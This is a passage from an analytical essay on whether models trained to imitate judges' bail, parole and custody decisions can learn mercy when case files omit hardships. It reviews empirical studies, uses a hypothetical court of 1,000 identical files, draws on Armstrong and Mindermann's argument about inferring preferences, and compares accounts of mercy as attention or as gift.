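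The researchers then tried to predict the boards' decisions. On a scale where 0 means that the facts do not help, a model with the prisoner's characteristics and a risk assessment scored 0.153. Adding the length of the hearing and the ratings of the prisoner's speech raised this to 0.205, mostly because of ratings such as remorse. Each extra point on the remorse rating multiplied the odds of parole by about 1.3. The transcripts therefore contain information that a table of facts omits, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and transcripts do not capture tears or gestures.

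However, remorse is different from hardship, and boards may reward it because they think remorseful people are less dangerous. Büschken and colleagues' method also has a category called "self-serving regret", for prisoners who dwell on what they have lost by being in prison, such as a job or time with their families. They treat this regret as a sign that someone has not changed. A prisoner who talks mainly about how much his daughter needs him could score highly in this category, so a fact that might make a commissioner pity him would count against him in the data.

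### One judge's model and everyone's model

Even if the text records a hardship, averaging many judges' decisions could dilute the mercy of the few who respond to it. Zambrano tested whether a model trained on one judge's rulings predicts that judge better than a model trained on many judges' rulings. He used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. French law lists factors that judges may consider in these cases but does not rank them, so judges have a lot of freedom.

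He trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and one pooled model on 11,975 rulings by other judges, which was 15 to 39 times as much data as each single-judge model had. Another language model, Llama 3.3, first turned each case into categories, such as what each parent asked for, where the child wanted to live, and whether either parent had a history of abuse. The models received these categories instead of the text.

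Because 67% of the children went to their mothers, Zambrano scored the models by macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of it that are right, and recall is the share of its real instances that the model finds. The score is the average over the three outcomes of

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

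He tried three kinds of algorithm and made 39 comparisons between a judge's own model and the pooled model on that judge's cases. The judge's own model scored higher in 31. The best score of any judge's model was 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the pooled model on its own test cases. That best score is based on only 63 rulings, seven of them for shared custody. In another run, the pooled model scored 88.59% on the same judge's cases, and the judge's own model scored 86.54%.

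Zambrano's results partly support his conclusion that the models capture stable individual patterns that do not transfer to other judges. With the random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, a judge's own model averaged about 84.6% on that judge's cases, compared with 79.2% for the pooled model and 78.5% for colleagues' models. Always predicting the mother would score about 27%, so most of what a model learned from one judge did transfer. For seven of the 13 judges, at least one colleague's model predicted the judge's rulings better than the judge's own model did.

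Siblings may explain part of the remaining gap. The cases contain 1.8 rulings on average, one for each child, and siblings usually live together. If Zambrano divided the rulings at random rather than by family, a judge's own model could have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's. The pooled model would not have had this help with the 13 judges' cases. Keeping each family's rulings together in either the training set or the test set would show how much of the advantage is real.

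Custody rulings are also a poor guide to leniency, since it is unclear which parent's home is the lenient choice. They do provide some evidence of stable pattern noise. The models that combined many decision trees relied mostly on the parents' requests and the child's wishes, but the weight given to practical matters, such as housing and work, varied widely from judge to judge. If one judge consistently made allowances for poor housing, a model trained only on her rulings could learn that.

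A French court would have trouble using such a model, because French law forbids anyone to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices. Violators face up to five years in prison. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with random French words before linking them to outcomes.

### Labels of fact and labels of judgement

Llama's categories may also omit the details that led a judge to be lenient, before training begins. A judge may hear that a father used to drink but has been sober for two years. If the addiction category is just marked "yes", the model can't distinguish him from a father who still drinks.

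Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested a related effect with everyday rules, such as which dogs an apartment building allows. They asked one group only factual questions, such as whether a dog in a picture looked aggressive, and used the answers to work out whether the dog broke the rule. They gave another group the rule and asked whether the dog broke it. The first method identified more violations, and models trained on its labels were harsher as a result.

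The first group may have been right about the dogs. People answering a factual question don't know what a "yes" will lead to, while people applying a rule can decide that a borderline case isn't serious enough to count.

This could remove compassion. Suppose a court orders 100 released defendants to be home by nine each evening. A clerk finds that 20 came home late at least once. The judge hears their explanations and finds only 12 in breach, because the other eight were visiting relatives in hospital. A model trained on the clerk's labels learns to report all 20. More data would not help, because the new labels would leave out the same excuses. Labels based on the judge's findings would account for those excuses, but they would also include any favouritism, if she had excused some of the eight because she liked them.

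Court decisions are already judgements, so a model that imitates bail rulings avoids the most obvious form of this mistake. The danger is greater when a court lacks enough past decisions and pays people to label examples instead. The model's builder may think that asking them factual questions is more objective and not notice that it also makes the model stricter. The experiment used pictures of dogs, and nobody's freedom was at stake, so it is hard to predict from it how much stricter a court's model would be.

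### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

Unlike these studies, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) varied how sympathetic a defendant was while keeping the rest of the case the same. It tested GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, by repeating an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. According to a summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, the case was based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

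The experiment had four versions of the appeal. The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o.

With 31 judges, each version had only about eight. Comparing the two precedents means comparing roughly 15 judges with 16, and if about half of them upheld the decision, the standard error of the difference is

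$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{15}+\frac{0.25}{16}}\approx 0.18$$

Precedent would have had to change the share by about 35 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the judges may have given precedent some weight that the experiment didn't detect. The effect of sympathy also seems limited. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture by Posner, describes the judges as influenced "at the margins" by the defendant's good or bad attributes.

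Sympathy in this sense is closer to liking someone than to compassion, and a defendant's attractive qualities have little to do with whether a lower court followed the law. A Washington Post column, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, called such factors "legally irrelevant" and suggested the result showed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Fallibility seems the better description for an appeal on a point of law. A fairer test of compassion would vary a hardship, such as a dying parent, in a sentencing case where the judge may consider it.

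Most importantly, nobody had trained GPT-4o to copy these judges. It learned from general text and from people's ratings of its answers, so its failure to respond to sympathy can't show that imitating judges loses their compassion. A model trained on the decisions of judges who respond to sympathy might well learn to do the same, provided the files recorded what moved those judges. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a newer model might react differently even without such training.

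### Lenient answers for the wrong reasons

Other work suggests that chatbots can become more lenient for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked GPT-4o and two other language models whether each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. According to arrest records, 47.6% did. All three models predicted reoffending more often than that, while the majority predictions of laypeople were close to the true rate. Predicting that someone will reoffend is not the same as recommending jail, but a court that relied on the models' answers would have treated many people as riskier than they were.

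The researchers also added an instruction to ignore characteristics such as race and to treat discrimination as illegal. In some set-ups, this caused what they call a catastrophic drop in predictions of reoffending. The extra leniency could not have been a response to hardship, because the instruction contained nothing about any defendant's circumstances. Someone who counted only the lenient answers could wrongly conclude that the instruction had made the model more merciful.

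In an earlier study, people who saw a photograph with each file predicted less reoffending, perhaps because a face made the defendant seem more human. The photographs came from a research database and showed strangers of the defendant's race, sex and age group, so they contained no new information about the defendant. Mallari and colleagues found that not all the language models showed this effect. Adding an image did change the models' predictions, but the researchers think this happened regardless of what the image showed.

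*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compares recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases. If 5% of those decisions were acts of mercy, there would be only seven or eight, too few for a chatbot's overall agreement with the human decisions to show whether it recognises hardship.

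## What imitation can and cannot recover

If the case files leave out the facts that moved the judges, a larger sample won't show whether a model agrees with them about mercy.

### A thousand identical files

In a hypothetical court, 1,000 defendants have identical files. One hundred of them care for a sick child, which the files don't mention but the judges learn at the hearings. The judges release 90 of the 100 carers and 360 of the other 900, or 450 defendants in all.

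A model trained on these decisions gives everyone a 45% probability of release. If the court releases only people above 50%, it jails all 1,000, including the 90 carers whom the judges released. If it releases 45% of the 1,000 by lottery, it frees about 45 carers instead of 90.

If the builder chose by accuracy, they would pick the harsher rule, because jailing everyone matches the judges' decisions in 55% of cases and the lottery matches them in only 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5%.

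Suppose instead that the judges had ignored the hearings and drawn 450 names from a hat. The database would hold the same 1,000 identical files, 450 marked as released and 550 as jailed. It would also be the same if the 100 favoured defendants had been friends of the judges. Any method that uses only the database must therefore give the same answer in all three cases, and a better algorithm or a million more files of the same kind would not help.

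Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write *X* for the recorded facts and *U* for the unrecorded ones. If *D* is 1 for release and 0 for jail, the variation among people with the same file is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D\mid X)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[D\mid X,U]\,\big|\,X\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(D\mid X,U)\,\big|\,X\big]$$

The total here is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. If *U* is whether the defendant cares for a sick child, the first term after the equals sign is 0.0225, so caring explains only 9% of the residual even though the judges freed nine carers in ten. Kleinberg and colleagues may therefore be right that unrecorded facts mostly misled New York's judges, even if the same residual contained most of the mercy those judges showed.

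### Adding a box to the form

Suppose the court now adds a box for a sick child and the builder retrains the model. The new model gives carers a 90% probability of release and everyone else 40%. With the cut-off at 50%, the court frees all 100 carers and nobody else. Agreement with the judges rises from 55% to 63%.

The new model is more lenient than the judges toward carers, because it frees the ten they jailed. It is much harsher toward the others, because it jails the 360 whom the judges released. Some of those 360 may have had a different hardship. If 60 of the 900 had a dying parent and the judges released all of them, the model would still predict a 40% chance of release for each, because the form has no box for dying parents.

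The wording of the box also matters. A man who looks after a disabled brother would leave the "sick child" box blank and get 40%. If the box read "someone at home depends on the defendant's care", he would get 90%, even if no judge had ever heard a case like his. The person who designed the form would have extended mercy to this new hardship, even though the model would seem to have done it.

### A kind judge and a mistaken one

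Recording whether a defendant cares for a child shows that judges treat carers differently, but not why. Suppose every defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, and two judges release all carers and jail everyone else. Judge Adams knows the risk and normally accepts no more than 20%, but she will accept 40% for a child's sake. Judge Brown never accepts more than 20%, but he wrongly believes that carers have only a 10% chance of missing court because they have a reason to stay.

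A model can imitate both judges perfectly without showing which of them is compassionate. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the court gave both judges accurate risk figures, Adams would go on releasing carers and Brown would stop. A model trained on either judge's earlier decisions would go on releasing them. Adams would want that, but Brown would now consider it a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is the policy *π* = *p*(*R*). They assume that the researcher already knows the whole policy and can predict what she would do in every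 situation, which is far more than he could learn from any court database.

Even then, every possible reward function fits. For any *R*, there is a planner that produces *π*, namely one that produces *π* whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also give three explanations that fit anybody's behaviour:

$$(p_\pi,\,0),\qquad (p_g,\,R_\pi),\qquad (-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$$

On the left, Judge Adams wants nothing and decides purely out of habit. In the middle, she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. On the right, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option.

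Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the decisions doesn't identify the judge's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the judge's decisions, so it can't be much shorter than a description of them. Each of these three explanations adds only a few instructions to that description, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a judge who wants to help the child from one who wants to harm the child and always fails.

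The true explanation of a person's decisions is probably longer than some false ones, because it has to state how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue informally that the true explanation is longer, and call this a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined exactly.

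Nobody seriously suspects Judge Adams of hating children, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions not learned from watching behaviour. A court, for example, could safely assume that its judges are fairly competent and don't wish children harm.

That assumption can't distinguish Adams from Brown, because both are ordinary judges. Telling them apart requires a more specific assumption, which could easily be wrong. To apply Rambachan's test to carers, a researcher would have to assume that judges consider a sick child only as evidence about risk, which is the point in dispute.

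### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful new data would be repeated decisions on one case. Suppose a court films its hearings, shows each film to several judges, and shows it to each of them again a year later among many others. The films have to include whatever the first judge saw, or the new judges would be deciding a different case. Three explanations of a 45% release rate then predict different amounts of agreement:

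| Why judges release 45% of people with identical files | A judge agrees with her own earlier decision | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| All judges respond in the same way to facts seen at the hearing | 100% | 100% |
| 45% of judges release everyone and the rest release nobody | 100% | about 50% |
| Every decision is a lottery | about 50% | about 50% |

Real courts would fall in between, but the two figures would give a rough estimate of how much of the residual is noise. Nobody has collected such data for bail, and even in the 1979 sentencing survey, each judge considered each offender only once.

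High agreement would rule out noise without proving compassion. If every judge preferred tidy defendants, the judges would agree just as well.

Daniel Chen's *Can AI Help Courts be Fair and Just?* proposes a check for such influences. It lists factors that should be irrelevant, including race, names, football results, the weather, the judge's lunchtime and the preceding case. In a fair court, neither the decisions nor the size of the residual should depend on any of them. Suppose Black and white robbers both get five years on average, but white robbers get between four and six and Black robbers between one and nine. The court would fail the condition on the residual because Black robbers' sentences are much less predictable. But a court that made every decision at random would pass both parts of the check, so passing doesn't show that a court is merciful.

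To find out whether judges respond to a hardship, researchers have to vary it. They could film two versions of a hearing that differ only in whether the defendant mentions a sick child, and show each version to half of the judges. If mentioning the child raised the release rate from 40% to 90%, 20 judges per version would almost certainly be enough to detect the effect. If it raised the rate only to 50%, the researchers would need nearly 400 per version for a good chance of detecting it.

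Adams and Brown would both respond to the child, so this experiment could not separate them either. A hardship that makes flight more likely could separate them. Suppose the defendant's mother is dying abroad. A judge who cares only about risk should become stricter, because the defendant now has a strong reason to leave the country. If judges become more lenient instead, compassion would be a better explanation than misjudged risk, unless they somehow overlooked the added flight risk.

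Written reasons would also help, provided judges give them for releases as well as refusals. Clerks should ask every defendant about hardships before the hearing, so that the record doesn't depend on what the judge chooses to mention.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to the reasons judges write, because writing a reason is behaviour too. A researcher who relies on these reasons assumes that judges mostly know and report their own motives. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's views of their own rationality are stable enough to settle the matter. They cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. It is still reasonable to give judges' reasons some weight, particularly if their decisions change when the hardship they mention is removed from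 the film.

### Attention or a gift

Whether a model could learn mercy even from ideal data depends partly on what mercy is. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose essay "Equity and Mercy" is central to the subject, thinks of it as close attention to a person's life. *Mercy in Context* describes her view that a merciful judge needs the kind of empathy people bring to reading novels. Such a judge considers the whole story of how someone came to do what he did, including his past and present hardships.

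If Nussbaum is right, a model could in principle learn mercy from records that contain the particulars of each case, because a judge who responds to something in one defendant's story should respond the same way to another defendant with the same story. On her view, either the ten carers in the example who stayed in jail had different stories from the other 90, or the judges failed to pay attention.

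Learning when a defendant's story calls for mercy would be much harder in practice than learning to use a box on a form. Reducing a hearing to ticked boxes loses most of what makes a judge sympathise with the defendant, just as reducing a novel to a list of facts loses most of what makes readers sympathise with its characters. A transcript keeps more of the story, but the fuller the story, the fewer defendants share it, so a model can't just average similar cases. It has to learn what makes very different stories call for mercy, which the test with unfamiliar hardships measures.

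On an older view, mercy is a gift that a judge may give but nobody can demand. Jeffrie Murphy and Jean Hampton's *Forgiveness and Mercy* is a well-known discussion of it. On this view, the ten jailed carers have no complaint, even if their stories were exactly like those of the 90 who went free, because the judges could have released all of the carers or none without wronging anyone.

If a judge is lenient because the crime was less serious or the offender had less choice about committing it, the legal scholar Dan Markel considers this "not mercy but rather the exercise of equitable or justice-enhancing discretion" (quoted in Hessick, 2026). Releasing a father for the sake of his sick child would still be mercy, because the child's illness has nothing to do with how much punishment he deserves. Markel is suspicious of mercy because, if everyone has a right to the same liberties, he finds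 it hard to see how sparing only some offenders respects that right.

Mercy given as a gift need not follow any pattern in the cases. Catholic University's *Mercy, Retribution, and the Sentencing Judge Transcript* mentions a time when an offender might receive mercy because a new monarch had just taken the throne and wanted to show power. A model given coronation dates could predict those pardons well but would learn nothing about the people who received them. If a ruler pardoned on impulse, a model could learn how often he pardoned people but not whom he would pardon, because his choices would be noise.

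But gifts can still follow a pattern. Parents don't owe their children birthday presents, yet anyone can predict when they will give them. A judge who thinks of mercy as a gift may still show it to nearly every carer who comes before her, and a model could learn that from her decisions as easily as if she thought she owed it to them. So the gift account doesn't show that a model can't learn mercy. It only removes the reason to expect judges to be consistent, so a researcher who finds them inconsistent can't conclude that they lacked mercy.

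Nussbaum's account is the more useful one for a court that wants to use a model. In a similar spirit, *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* proposes a law that would make mercy less arbitrary. Courts would start from the punishment an offender deserves, and the offender could argue for mercy as far as public safety allowed. If judges had to explain what persuaded them, such a law would also produce the written reasons that court records lack.

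### When mercy becomes a rule

A court that accounts for a sick child by ticking a box, instead of using discretion, provides a different kind of justice. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) calls discretionary moral judgment "equitable justice" and a system that prefers standardization to discretion "codified justice". A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss each other's work, notes that codified justice is older than AI. Re and Solow-Niederman's examples include the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use to decide disability benefits.

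"Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice" predicts that AI will push courts towards codified justice because it is cheaper and looks impartial. It also predicts that people's values will change with the technology. A public used to quick, uniform decisions may come to see a judge's individual mercy as a defect.

One response they discuss is to build equitable judgment into the software. The model with the extra box does this for carers, which helps the ten whom the judges would have jailed. But it turns an act of mercy into a rule. Defendants will learn which box leads to release, and some will tick it falsely. The court will then need a definition of "sick" and some form of proof, and the box won't help a father whose child's illness doesn't meet that definition.

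Another response is to have software handle routine cases and people handle those that need discretion. Jotwell's reviewer compares this to football, where video review generally settles whether a goal was scored but is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off. In the example, all 1,000 files look routine, so the court can't identify the carers and send them to a human judge until somebody has asked each defendant about his family. The judge and the model can then both have the answer, and the remaining question is who should weigh it. Manchanda and colleagues argue that people must be available to correct a model when the data are wrong or a case has extenuating circumstances.

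Uniformity appeals especially to people who have received little mercy. The New Republic's *There's No App for Justice* recalls that Sherry Turkle asked students about computer judges for a book published in 1995. White students were generally wary, and one said that judges need compassion for people's particular circumstances. African American students told her that a computer would not see a Black face and assume guilt. According to *When Mercy Discriminates*, lawmakers introduced mandatory sentences partly because judges' leniency went mostly to well-off white defendants. A model that imitates past decisions could disappoint both groups of students, because it could overlook people's circumstances and still reproduce judges' prejudice.

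Individual treatment and equality don't have to conflict. *What's Wrong with Sentencing Equality?* distinguishes formal equality, which requires the same result in cases that look alike, from equitable equality, which takes account of relevant differences between people. It also discusses two scholars who defend even lotteries as fair. The lottery in the example gives all 1,000 defendants an equal chance, but it is still unfair by the equitable standard, because a carer and a man who lives alone are in different positions even if their files look the same.

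### The cases compared

None of the studies of judges and clinicians tested a model on decisions known to have been made out of compassion, or on a hardship missing from its training cases. A few studies changed a single fact, but never a hardship such as a sick child. In the table, "residual" includes facts that the researchers suspected were there but could not confirm.

| Records | What the model imitated | What the residual held | Tests for compassion |
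|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' diagnoses (Goldberg) | Each psychologist's use of test scores | Inconsistency and some sound judgment | None |
| US sentencing survey (Clancy and colleagues) | Nothing; the researchers analysed the sentences directly | Judges' different views of crimes and records, and chance | None on a model; judges saw changes in age and other facts |
| New York City bail (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Decisions to release or jail | Demeanour, mood, ability to pay and perhaps family hardship | None |
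| North Carolina bail (Ludwig and Mullainathan) | Decisions to jail, using files and photographs | Most of the variation, including what defendants said | Changed faces, not hardships |
| Harris County bail (Manchanda and colleagues) | Each magistrate's personal bonds | Form errors, events in other counties and details of the case | None, though some magistrates had written down their reasons |
| Israeli parole (Danziger and colleagues) | Nothing; the researchers analysed the rulings directly | Perhaps fatigue, scheduling and circumstances raised at the hearing | None |
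| Alzheimer's scans (Hüyük and colleagues) | Doctors' orders for brain scans | Perhaps patients' fears and wishes, and research timetables | None |
| Indian bail judgments (Srivastava and colleagues) | Outcomes, using summaries of the judgments | Anything the judge or the summary left out | None |
| Kentucky and Nevada parole (Büschken and colleagues) | Boards' decisions, using prisoners' words | Tears, gestures and most of the other variation | None |
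| French custody rulings (Zambrano) | Individual judges' rulings | Details lost when software sorted the cases into categories | None |
| War-crimes appeal (Posner and Saran) | Nothing; GPT-4o had no training on these judges' decisions | Not applicable | Changed how sympathetic the defendant seemed, not his hardships |
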